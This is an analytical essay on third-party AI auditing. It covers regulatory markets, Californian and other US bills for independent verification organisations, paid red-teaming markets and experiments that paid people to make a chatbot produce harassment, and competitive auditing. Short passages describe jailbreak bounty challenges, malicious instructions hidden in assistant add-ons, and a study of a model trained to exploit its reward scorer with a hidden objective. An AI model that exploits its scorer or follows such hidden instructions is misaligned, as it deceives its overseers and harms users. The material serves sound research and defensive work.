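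The companies are racing each other to market. An unsafe company works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability r it suffers a disaster and loses everything. In the paper's main example, the winner's prize is worth 100 per period, precautions cost 1, s is 1.5 and r is 0.6. If the auditor is careless, two safe companies earn 49 each on average. A company that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 60, and the rival loses 1. Both therefore cut corners, and each earns 30.

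A careful auditor changes this by slowing any unsafe company it catches to half the safe speed. Being unsafe against a safe rival then earns about 44 instead of 60, which is less than the 49 from staying safe. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company earns 39 and an unsafe one at most 25. Each company therefore does best by being safe, whatever its rival does.

Auditing is useful in what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where companies cut corners although they would be better off as a group if they didn't. When the prize is large compared with the cost of precautions, the zone is roughly

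1 − 1/s < r < 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, it covers risks from 33% to 78%. Below that range, the companies as a group gain more from speed than they lose from disasters. Above it, the risk of disaster is enough to make them act safely without an auditor.

The government's difficulty is that it can't tell careful auditors from careless ones. A flat payment to all of them changes nothing, since careless auditors would still earn more. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. "Adversarial" incentives are a bounty for each unsafe company caught. "Vigilant" incentives are a payment that every auditor receives, but which the government takes back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn on average:

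| Companies' strategy | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a good auditor deters companies from unsafe behavior and then has no violations to catch. A larger bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of 2, careful auditors would make a profit of 0.2 while companies were unsafe, but would lose 1 as soon as companies responded by becoming safe. The vigilant payment rewards deterrence as well as detection, so careful auditing is profitable in the bottom row, where companies adjust to the auditor they face.

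For careful auditors to do better there, the payment g must satisfy

g > (profit of a careless auditor − profit of a careful one) / (1 − q²)

where q is the careless auditor's chance of detecting an unsafe company. With q = 0, the payment must exceed 1. If careless auditors caught half of the unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.33, and 1.2 would no longer be enough.

Bova and colleagues let auditors and companies copy more successful peers over time and occasionally try something new. Under the bounty, no auditor in the dilemma zone stays careful, while under the vigilant payment many but not all do. Once companies are reliably safe, a careless auditor earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2 (top row), so auditors begin to slack off and unsafe companies return.

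Several other results bear on how a government might design such a scheme:

- Paying even a fifth of the money as bounties makes the whole system collapse, though a tenth does little damage.
- A detection rate of about 0.6 works best in the main version. Higher rates, or much larger payments, also slow companies in cases where speed is worth the risk.
- Cutting the number of auditors from 50 to 10 makes no difference, but cutting the number of companies to 10 makes auditing less effective.
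- A public regulator with the same detection rate deters all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. It also goes on penalising companies outside the zone, where private auditors mostly give up.

The last result is the paper's argument for private auditors over a public regulator, and it depends on counting only the companies' own gains and losses, as the main version of the model does. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the social benefit of getting the technology early, excessive regulation stops being an important concern. The private auditors' advantage should then shrink too. Because a CV-ranking tool harms mainly outsiders, the model gives little reason to prefer private regulators to a public one for such a tool.

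The model also leaves out competition for clients, the defining feature of a regulatory market. Companies are matched with auditors and can't shop for an easy one, nobody pays bribes, and the government funds the extra payment. These conditions are closer to the Gujarat experiment, with its assigned auditors and central fund, than to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. The threat of losing a licence does resemble the vigilant payment, because a regulator keeps its income until someone finds a failure it should have caught. But in a real market part of that income depends on pleasing clients, and the model doesn't show which pressure would be stronger.

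### What American legislators have enacted

American bills use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a private body that a government approves to assess AI systems. Fathom, the group behind the idea, sponsored the best-known bill, California's SB 813. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the bill's original version as offering developers some protection from liability if they voluntarily obtained certification to a heightened standard of care.

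That protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the successive versions, shows three stages:

- At first, certification was an affirmative defence. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage could answer the claim by proving that its system had a certificate when the harm occurred.
- Next came a rebuttable presumption. The court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.
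- In the final law, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A judge or jury may consider it and still find against the developer.

The law also keeps less of the regulatory market model than its origins suggest. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, much as private regulators would. But the state sets no outcome for them to achieve, and the law expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO. An earlier version would have created a commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not have the expertise to cover every use of AI, and the final law omits it.

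| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who must take part | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Became law in September 2026 | No developer | The state approves IVOs, and courts may consider their audits |
| California AB 1405 | Became law in September 2026 | Anyone offering AI audits | Auditors must join a state registry |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in 2026 | Large developers of the most capable models | Yearly independent audit |
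| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | Became law in April 2026 | Nobody | A legislative commission studies whether to license IVOs |
| Federal Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, released June 2026 | Large developers of the most capable models | Checks by a licensed IVO twice a year |

StateScoop reported the two Californian signings in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported SB 813, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, 2026). So far, Virginia has authorised only a study (Tech Jacks Solutions, *Virginia Becomes First State to Legislate Toward Independent AI Safety Verification*, 2026).

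The federal draft comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's design, because it would both license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and require developers to buy their services. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) dates the draft's release to 4 June. A federal centre would license the IVOs, review their findings, refer problems to the Attorney General and revoke licences. But the IVOs would mostly check whether developers comply with the Act and whether their safety plans are adequate, which is closer to what a notified body does than to inventing new forms of regulation.

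The same is true of a bill in Connecticut. *Connecticut AI bill advances with a stronger compliance mandate*, by the testing company Nemko, compares the bill's verification provisions to European conformity assessment. The technology trade association TechNet complained in mid-2026 that Connecticut's pilot programme, California's bill and an IVO proposal in Ohio would subject developers to several conflicting sets of "best practices".

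*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several earlier Californian bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature. Business groups had argued that no framework existed to decide who could audit AI or by what standards. SB 813 is meant to remove that objection by having California approve auditors before it requires audits. Developers may still not hire the approved auditors, since the law gives them little in return.

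### Capture, measurement and cheap legal protection

Critics fear that private regulators will come to serve the companies that pay them, a problem known as capture. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk but argue that a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and that regulators would have a motive to report rivals who cheat. Bova and colleagues add that if there are many auditors, even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them.

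A company needs only one lenient regulator, though, and Chilean car inspections became more lenient when a rival arrived, despite weekly government visits. Having few regulators also makes it harder to punish them. If five regulators share 1,000 companies equally, revoking one licence leaves 200 companies looking for a new regulator at once, so a government might well hesitate to do it. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easy. These would help, but easy switching also makes it easier to leave a strict regulator.

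An assessor can depend on the company it investigates even without charging it fees. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the inquiry used $400,000 worth of AI processing and ran on credits that OpenAI had paid for. The case shows that investigations can be expensive and that the company under investigation may be the easiest source of the money, though it doesn't show that METR softened its findings. SB 813 lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different IVO the next year.

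Both historical failures that Hadfield and Clark cite were also failures of public oversight. Nobody formally supervised the rating agencies, which were also legally protected from claims over their errors. The American aviation regulator did supervise Boeing's certification work, but with far too little money. Fees from companies could cover some of the cost of regulation, as Hadfield and Clark say, but the government would still need its own budget and technical experts to check the private regulators. That weakens the case for the scheme, because a shortage of public expertise was one reason for proposing it.

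A second group of objections concerns measurement. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Numerical targets are easy to write, but a model can meet them and still behave badly when users ask questions outside the test. A Chinese standard for generative AI, for example, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

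Regulators are even harder to judge on rare harms. Suppose a good regulator's clients each have a 0.1% chance of a serious incident in a year, a bad regulator's clients each have a 0.5% chance, and each regulator has 200 clients. The bad regulator still has about a 37% chance of a year without any incident, so a clean record is weak evidence that a regulator is good. Bova and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse if auditing works, because there are then fewer incidents to judge the auditors by.

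Hadfield and Clark propose using principles and expert judgement where numerical measures don't work, as in the bioweapons example. That is sensible, but it changes the scheme, because the experts can't observe how many attacks a red-teaming firm's methods prevent and would instead judge whether those methods look sound. Governments already assess methods and competence when they accredit testing laboratories. Regulatory markets are distinctive because they promise to let regulators work however they like as long as the results are good, but this holds mainly for harms that are frequent and visible.

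The third objection applies to schemes that reward certification with legal protection. If a certificate cuts a developer's expected legal costs from 100 to 50, the developer will pay up to 50 for it, however superficial the examination, and injured people will find it harder to win compensation. Supporters can reply that a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something, and that a rebuttable presumption still lets victims win by proving carelessness, but the evidence victims need is usually in the developer's hands. California's final wording avoids most of this danger by removing most of the legal protection. Requiring developers to buy a private regulator's services, as Hadfield and Clark propose, is the better solution because it needs no legal protection to attract customers.

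### A private regulator for the CV-ranking tool

In an example about hiring, Hadfield and Clark suggest that a private regulator applying for a licence might have to show that it achieves a government-defined goal of non-discrimination or demographic representation. These two goals can conflict, because a hiring tool may treat equally qualified men and women alike and still produce an unrepresentative shortlist if more qualified men than qualified women apply.

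The government could choose among at least three outcomes:

- **Shortlisting rates.** The share of applicants who reach the shortlist must not differ between groups by more than a set amount. Employers hold the necessary records, if they may lawfully collect data on ethnicity or disability. A gap may reflect differences in who applied, however, and a developer can close it by adjusting the ranks without making the tool any better at judging people.
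- **Paired CVs.** Changing only the name or another sign of group membership must not change the rank. A regulator can test this without an employer's help, but the test misses bias that works through career gaps, hobbies or postcodes unless the testers vary those too.
- **Missed talent.** The tool must not reject good candidates from one group more often than from another. This is closest to what applicants care about, and the hardest to measure, because nobody sees how rejected people would have performed. Employers could learn something by interviewing a random sample of those whom the tool ranked low, but they would have to pay for the interviews.

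The most practical way to check the regulators themselves is with paired CVs. Suppose officials submit 2,000 pairs, each with one CV under a man's name and one under a woman's, to the tools that one regulator oversees. Leaving ties aside, fair tools should favour the woman's CV in about half the pairs. Chance alone would rarely move that share by more than about two percentage points, so 45% would be strong evidence of a failure. With 100 pairs, chance could easily produce the same result. Officials would have to keep the test CVs secret, or regulators would tune their clients' tools to pass.

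A number would not settle every case. Hadfield and Clark criticise an international standard on AI bias for treating discrimination as a statistical question, when judges and juries decide it by weighing the circumstances. Their example of a principle bans only "unjustifiable" disadvantage, so someone must decide whether an employer had a good reason for the criterion that caused the disadvantage. A private regulator could make a first judgement, but a court would still need to have the final decision.

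For this CV-ranking tool, much of the benefit would come from the first step, in which a public authority sets at least the goal and any developer or applicant can see it. Under the AI Act, the developer picks its own measure of bias and its own threshold. The EU could publish a limit on bias for such tools and keep internal control, without licensing any private regulators. Licensing would become worthwhile if private firms found much better ways to detect bias than developers or public authorities use now, and if officials could tell which firms had done so.

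## How would a market that pays testers for each failure work?

Private firms would have good reason to get better at detecting bias if someone paid them for each case they found. In April 2024, the economists Rehse, Valet and Walter of ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, proposed such a market in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*. Their proposal concerns the most capable general-purpose AI models. The AI Act requires developers of these models to carry out adversarial testing, in which people or programs repeatedly try to make a model misbehave.

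The large developers have already run exercises like this themselves. Rehse and colleagues complain that the exercises usually lacked a clear goal, so nobody could say when testing was sufficient. Developers also decided how to reward the testers and which results to report, which invited cherry-picking.

### Putting a price on failure

No test can show that a language model never misbehaves, because any combination of letters and symbols is a possible input. Rehse and colleagues therefore aim only to measure how difficult it is to elicit unwanted behaviour in a particular use. They specify the use because whether an output is harmful depends on the setting. Invented facts, for example, are fine in a short story but not in political news. They suggest measuring difficulty by the effort testers need, approximated by the money spent or the testers' skill level.

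Suppose each attempt takes $5 worth of a tester's time. If one attempt in ten makes a model fail, finding a failure costs $50 on average. If only one in a hundred does, it costs $500. An organiser could learn roughly how hard it is to make a model fail by starting with a low reward and raising it until testers report failures. A regulator could compare these rewards across models more easily than it could compare lists of embarrassing outputs.

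The price also depends on the testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and 190 of them were automated. If software cuts the cost of an attempt from 5 to 0.05, the price of a failure in the harder model drops from 500 to 5, although the model hasn't changed. Prices are comparable only between tests that use similar testers at about the same time.

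### Four roles and their incentives

The proposal separates four roles. The developer supplies the model and pays for the test. An organiser recruits people and runs the platform they use to access the model. Testers look for inputs that produce unwanted behaviour. Validators check that each input falls within the agreed use, decide whether the output is unwanted and judge how serious it is. The organiser, testers and validators should be independent of the developer.

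A tester's reward rises with the harm of the behaviour they report, which encourages testers to look for serious failures. Novel behaviour also earns more, to discourage testers from all reporting the same obvious failure.

Testers will keep trying as long as the expected reward exceeds the cost of an attempt. Suppose an attempt costs 5 and finding a failure earns 100. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the average reward is 10 per attempt. If the developer improves the model until only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the average reward falls to 1 and the testers leave, much as auditors stopped being careful under the bounty in Bova and colleagues' model. The organiser must then raise the rewards or add a fixed fee.

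A tester paid only a fixed fee earns it even if they find nothing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which describes a hypothetical developer testing its safeguards with contractors and a public bounty programme, warns that testers may have too little motivation. A contractor who hopes the developer will hire them again may even prefer to find few failures.

Because the developer pays the rewards, it saves money on every failure that it finds and repairs beforehand. Ignoring the cost of the repair, it gains from searching for a failure itself when

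k < q × R

where k is the cost of finding the failure in-house, q is the chance that an outside tester would find it, and R is the reward. With a reward of 500 and a 60% chance of outside discovery, the developer will spend up to 300 to find the failure first.

Some contract terms would remove this incentive. If a contract caps the total bill at 10,000 and the reward is 500 per failure, the developer pays for at most 20 failures. A developer that expects testers to find 60 would therefore save nothing by repairing 30 of them. Subsidies for small firms could also remove the incentive. Rehse and colleagues suggest cheap capital or earmarked funding for start-ups. If the government refunds the rewards, a start-up has no reason to avoid them, but a fixed grant that it may keep if testers find little would preserve the incentive.

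Rehse and colleagues also call making developers pay an "elegant" solution, because developers would then bear the social costs of their technology. They would bear only part of those costs, because their bill depends on the rewards and not on the harm. If a bias in the CV-ranking tool costs applicants 50,000 and the reward for finding it is 500, the developer pays for at most a hundredth of the harm.

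The organiser is the weakest part of the design. Rehse and colleagues take financial audits as their model for who pays, so the developer commissions the organiser, which is the auditee-pays arrangement again. An organiser can please its client without falsifying anything by wording the task in a way that lowers the number of failures.

Feffer and colleagues tested how the wording of instructions to testers affects the number of successful attacks. They took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic and Meta, and rewrote them into 45 versions that named different risks with different degrees of precision. An AI attacker then used each version against five AI models, making 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named a risk very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples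 of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Human testers may respond differently, but a public authority would still do well to approve the instructions itself and to assign the organiser at random, as Gujarat does with its pollution auditors.

### Does paying for novelty help?

The ZEW economists tested their reward formula in two experiments, one in April 2025 with 521 participants and one in July 2025 with 554. They preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. The fullest account is in Walter's dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), which includes a chapter written with Rehse and Valet.

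Participants recruited online in the United States tried to make a chatbot produce harassing replies. The chatbot ran on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model with loose safeguards, which the researchers chose so that success would vary from person to person. Each participant held three chats and received a fixed payment plus a bonus for the best reply in each chat.

Two programs did the validators' job. OpenAI's moderation program scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1. A second program scored each reply's novelty, also from 0 to 1, by comparing its meaning with the replies from all earlier chats in the same group. A reply that closely resembled one from an earlier chat scored near 0. The program ignored other replies from the same chat, so participants could rework an idea within a chat without losing novelty.

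The researchers randomly assigned participants to earn bonuses either for harassment alone or for harassment multiplied by novelty. Only the second group saw the novelty scores. Multiplying by a number below 1 reduces pay, which might make people try less hard, so in the second experiment the researchers rescaled novelty to run from 1 to 2. Suppose the bonus is 10 and a reply scores 0.8 for harassment and 0.5 for novelty:

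| Payment rule | Calculation | Payment | Payment per unit of novelty-weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 10 × 0.8 | 8 | 20 |
| Harm and novelty, first experiment | 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Harm and novelty, second experiment | 10 × 0.8 × 1.5 | 12 | 30 |

The researchers judged success by "novelty-weighted" harm, which is the harassment score times the novelty score on its original scale, or 0.4 in this example. They expected novelty pay to raise it, but it fell in both experiments:

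| Average score | First experiment, harm-only pay | First experiment, novelty pay | Second experiment, harm-only pay | Second experiment, novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Novelty | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Novelty-weighted harm | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Novelty pay reduced harassment by about a quarter and left novelty almost unchanged. Low pay can't be the main reason, because the same thing happened in the second experiment, where novelty pay was the more generous rule and both groups sent about the same number of messages. Walter suggests that participants struggled to pursue two goals at once. Even when people in both groups used the same approach, those on novelty pay usually got replies that were less harassing. The novelty score also gave them little guidance, because it showed that others had already covered an area but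 not where to look instead.

Both experiments give fairly strong evidence of the drop in harassment, but weaker evidence on the combined measure. If novelty pay had no effect, chance would produce gaps this large on that measure about 5% of the time in the first experiment and 7% in the second. Among the last 5% of replies in the second experiment, the two groups scored almost the same. The experiments therefore show clearly that novelty pay didn't help on average, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

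Novelty pay looks better if we count only seriously harassing replies, those scoring at least 0.5 for harassment. Among these, it raised average novelty from 0.41 to 0.42 in the first experiment and from 0.40 to 0.42 in the second. Walter therefore recommends setting a minimum level of harm before rewarding novelty. That seems sensible, but the gains are small and neither experiment tested such a minimum. Counting only successes also loses some of the benefit of random assignment, since the people who succeed under one payment rule may differ from those who succeed under the other.

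Skill seems to have mattered more than the pay formula. The half of participants who earned the most produced nearly all of the novelty-weighted harm, whichever way the researchers paid them. Part of that gap arises because the researchers split participants by their bonuses, which depended on the same scores. But participants also relied most on approaches that worked poorly, which training could correct. Walter advises organisers to choose skilled testers and teach them effective methods before refining the pay.

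*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, an earlier draft by Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), also compares costs. Compared with harm-only pay, each euro of bonus under novelty pay bought more novelty-weighted harm in the first experiment and less in the second. We shouldn't read much into this, because the formulas pay different amounts for an identical reply. As the last column of the payment table shows, the first formula pays half as much as harm-only pay, and the second pays one and a half times as much. Walter's later version also attributes the first experiment's saving to the formula rather than to better testing.

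These experiments covered only one part of the proposed market. Both groups earned more for more harmful replies, so we can't tell whether paying for failures works better than a flat fee. No developer paid the rewards, so it remains a prediction that having to pay would encourage developers to test beforehand. The participants were members of the public who typically spent 34 to 37 minutes on the whole task, and professional testers might cope better with two goals.

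### What AI bounty programmes have found

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security holes, and some AI companies have extended these bounties to the behaviour of their models. But the security bounty OpenAI opened in 2023, which offered $200 to $20,000 for flaws in its systems, excluded cases in which a model merely gave a harmful answer.

The closest precedent for paying people to find failures in the CV-ranking tool is a contest that Twitter held in 2021. Twitter's software cropped pictures automatically by predicting where people would look first, and the company offered five prizes, worth $7,000 in total, to people who could show how this caused harm. The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the software favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. Another entrant found that it favoured English over Arabic text. Twitter had published the code, so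 entrants could run as many experiments as they liked. It had also published a scoring guide, so they knew how the judges would weigh the type of harm and the number of people affected. But Twitter had already begun to phase out automatic cropping, so the contest doesn't show how a company would react to bad news about a product it still depends on.

Far more people took part at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, where about 2,200 competed for points by testing eight language models and produced more than 17,000 conversations. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on 26 interviews and their observations of three public red-teaming events. They think such events help teach the public how AI systems fail. They also point out an imbalance of power, because the public may test systems that companies have already built but has no direct say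 in systems still in development.

Anthropic has offered larger prizes for a narrower task. It promised up to $15,000 to anyone who found a general way around a new safeguard against dangerous requests. In early 2025 it reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on this without success. It then opened a revised version to the public for a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed every stage, and Anthropic paid $55,000. The second result suggests caution about treating an unclaimed prize as proof of safety, though it doesn't prove that the first safeguard was flawed, because the two versions differed.

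A prize for complete success also leaves most participants with nothing. An opinion piece in Fast Company Middle East argues that red teaming should be public and paid. Paying for each valid failure would spread the money more widely than a few large prizes. The split would probably still be uneven, because half of the participants in the ZEW experiments found little.

These programmes suggest that modest sums can attract outsiders who find real failures. They are weaker evidence that the market Rehse and colleagues propose would work, because the developers all took part voluntarily, and Twitter and Anthropic also set the rules for testing their own systems.

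### Trivial reports, disputes, silence and lawsuits

Any market that pays for reports will attract worthless ones. If a report costs 2 to write and earns 100 when accepted, it is worth sending whenever its chance of acceptance is above 2%. Software that writes reports lowers that threshold. The organiser must also pay to check reports. If each check costs 20 and one report in twenty is valid, the organiser spends 400 on checks for every failure it confirms.

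A refundable deposit would discourage reports that validators are unlikely to accept. If testers lose a deposit of 10 whenever validators reject a report, a tester profits on average only if the chance of acceptance is above about 11%. But deposits also deter testers who have little money or whose unusual findings a validator might misjudge. An organiser could instead limit newcomers to a few reports until validators have accepted some of them.

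Disputes over validity are harder to settle. A tester who finds a security hole can usually prove it by breaking in again, but people can disagree about whether a reply is harassment or a ranking is unfair. Because the developer pays the tester for each accepted report, neither should judge whether a report is valid. Rehse and colleagues note that in developers' own exercises, testers often assessed their own success.

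Validators should earn the same fee whichever way they decide. The organiser can check their care by including reports whose correct verdict it already knows, much as the back-checks in Gujarat caught careless pollution auditors. Two validators could judge each report without knowing who sent it, and a third could decide if they disagree. Having testers judge one another would be cheaper, but it might lower quality. In *The Creativity Contest*, an experiment on eliciting ideas, employees shared more ideas when peers rather than managers judged them, but the ideas were less useful.

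Clear criteria published in advance would prevent some disputes. However, if human testers respond as the simulated ones did, explicit definitions of harm may lead them to find fewer failures. An organiser could give testers a broad task and put the detailed definitions in a separate scoring guide.

Someone also has to write those definitions. ZEW's *Artificial Intelligence Needs to Be Secure* (2024), an account of a debate in Brussels, reports Rehse's view that civil society should take part because judging a model's behaviour sometimes depends on values as well as technology. Rehse conceded that the effort required makes this difficult. One remedy would be to pay civil society groups for their time from the same fees that fund the test.

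Testers may also keep a finding to themselves. Suppose a failure earns 100 today but would earn 300 in next year's test of a similar model, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else reports it before then. The expected reward for waiting is 150, so the tester waits. Paying only the first person to report a failure makes waiting riskier if there are many testers. Novelty pay also discourages waiting, because a finding loses value once someone reports a similar one. The organiser should also exclude the developer's staff from any share of the rewards, or an engineer could leave a flaw in place and tip off a friend.

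For job applicants, the developer's silence matters more. A developer could bind testers to secrecy and then leave the failures they find unrepaired. At the Brussels debate, OpenAI's representative wanted to be sure that the AI Act would not force companies to disclose internal secrets. As a compromise, the organiser could report each confirmed failure to the developer and the market surveillance authority at the same time, then publish a short summary after a fixed period for repairs. The summary could describe the failure and who it affects without revealing how the system works.

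Finally, testers can get into legal trouble. Many AI companies' terms of use forbid attempts to produce harmful output, and exceeding the owner's permission may break laws against unauthorised computer access. Even a small risk can keep testers away. A tester who expects to earn 100 but has a 1% chance of facing 20,000 in legal costs would lose 100 on average. The developer can remove most of this risk by giving written permission for specific systems and methods, and by promising not to sue testers or close their accounts if they keep to those limits. Testers who use invented CVs also avoid handling real applicants' personal data.

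### A bounty for the CV-ranking tool

Rehse and colleagues wrote the ZEW design for general-purpose models, but it requires a defined use before testing can start, and a general-purpose model has thousands. A high-risk system such as the CV-ranking tool meets this requirement more easily, because it has one use, which its developer must describe anyway. The separate roles and the developer's reason to test beforehand also apply to high-risk systems.

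The AI Act's duty of adversarial testing doesn't cover CV-ranking tools, so their developers would have to invite outside testers voluntarily. These tools are also harder to access than public chatbots. Developers sell them to employers, so the organiser would have to host a copy for the testers.

The two kinds of system also fail differently. One harassing reply is a failure in itself, but a low rank for one CV may only mean that the applicant is less qualified. To show that the ranking tool has failed, a tester has to find a pattern, for example that it ranks otherwise identical CVs lower when they mention a career break for childcare.

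With enough testers, chance will produce such patterns even in a fair tool. If 200 testers each make one comparison, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, about ten testers will report a false bias. A validator can reject most of these reports by repeating the comparisons on new CVs. Each false finding has a 5% chance of surviving the repeat, so on average only 0.5 of the ten will remain. Without this step, the developer would pay for ten failures that don't exist and might make the tool worse by trying to correct them.

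The organiser would need new definitions of harm and novelty. Harm could combine the size of the gap in rank with the number of applicants it affects. Novelty could mean a group, occupation or cause that no earlier report covers. Given how participants handled the novelty score in the experiments, it seems better to start with a simpler rule that pays only for the first report of each pattern, requires a minimum level of harm, and pays more for greater harm. With a bonus of 1,000 and a harm score of 0.6, the first tester to report the childcare pattern would earn 600 and later testers would earn nothing.

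Rehse and colleagues advise choosing testers and validators to suit the system's use. For a hiring tool, that would mean recruiters, employment lawyers and people from groups the tool might disadvantage. Many of them have never tested software, so the organiser would need to train them.

A bounty can't replace the developer's own assessment, but it is useful as an addition to internal control because outsiders may notice groups and job types that the developer never thought to check. Testers look where they expect the worst failures, so their reports don't show how accurate the tool is for ordinary applicants, which the developer must document. Testers also don't examine the tool's training data or the developer's quality management system.

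As long as bounties are voluntary, developers of the worst tools are probably the least likely to offer them, because they would expect to pay the most. At 600 per failure, a developer that expects testers to find 60 failures faces a bill of 36,000, while one that expects five faces a bill of 3,000.

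## What changes when several auditors examine the same system?

Certifiers who compete to be hired have a reason to be lenient. When several auditors instead examine the same CV-ranking tool and earn more for finding problems the others missed, the lenient ones earn less. This arrangement, called competitive auditing, is rare for AI but well established for the programs that run cryptocurrency services. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) describes one platform, Code4rena, that has run more than 450 such audits, with independent judges checking what the auditors report.

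The AI Act leaves little room for several auditors to examine the same system. It bars developers from applying to two notified bodies, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one but also prevents a second official opinion. Developers can still hire extra auditors voluntarily.

### What a second look adds

Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n auditors finds it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 66% for three auditors and 83% for five. But if all five run the same test on the same data, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 30%.

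Most real cases lie in between. Suppose each auditor has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw in half of a tool's flaws, and the usual methods never find the other half. One auditor finds 30% of all flaws on average, but five find just under 50%, instead of the 83% they would find if each had an independent 30% chance of finding every flaw. A sixth auditor using the same methods would add almost nothing, but one using a different method could add a lot.

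An experiment with AI models suggests that auditors' access to evidence matters as much as their methods. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. Three found the problem with the help of the training data. The fourth had no access to that data and failed. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, but the result suggests that auditors who all lack the same evidence may all miss the same flaw.

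Anthropic later gave the same task to AI auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four fully independent agents, each with a 13% success rate, would have about a 43% chance of at least one success, so the pooled agents did roughly as well as four independent ones might have. The comparison is loose because the pooled agents also had to pick out the right answer.

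### Should auditors vote?

More auditors also raise more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, five of them will produce at least one false report 23% of the time. Requiring a majority removes nearly all of these, but it also removes most of the true ones:

| Rule | Chance of catching a real flaw | Chance of a false alarm | Dishonest auditors needed to guarantee a pass |
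|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor decides | 30% | 5% | 1 |
| Three of five must agree | 16% | 0.1% | 3 |
| Any one of five is enough | 83% | 23% | 5 |

When flaws are hard to find, five auditors who vote do worse than one who decides alone. It is better to accept a report from any single auditor and have a validator repeat the test, because confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it.

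Voting works better when most auditors would spot the problem on their own. Add-ons to AI assistants can contain malicious instructions. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined six methods of scanning these add-ons and approved an add-on only if at least four methods classified it as safe. The best single method caught 94% of the 779 malicious add-ons, missing about 44, and rejected none of the 300 harmless ones. The six together missed about 12 malicious add-ons but wrongly rejected about 14 harmless ones. Overall accuracy rose from 96.0% to 97.6%. Some scanners had been used to select candidates for the malicious label, so these figures may overstate the scanners' accuracy.

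### Pooling measurements of bias

Auditors can also combine their data. To measure whether a CV-ranking tool shortlists men and women at similar rates, an auditor needs many realistic CVs, but each employer or campaign group may have only a few hundred from one line of work. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) studied auditors who examine the same platform for different purposes. It found that collaboration generally makes audits more accurate. But when the auditors coordinated their queries extensively beforehand, accuracy often fell as more of them joined.

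The auditors don't need to show one another any CVs. Each can report how many men and women were in its sample and how many of each the tool shortlisted. The totals can then be used to calculate the gap in shortlisting rates for the whole pool. This is more reliable than averaging each auditor's own gap, which may be based on only a few women in one sample and only a few men in another.

It is also easy to corrupt. Suppose honest auditors together report that the tool shortlisted 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. A dishonest auditor could cut the gap to about 1 point by reporting 125 invented women, all shortlisted. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on a model that flags toxic comments. The true gap between comments about two religious groups was 23 points, and two dishonest auditors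 among 22 were enough to make the model look fair.

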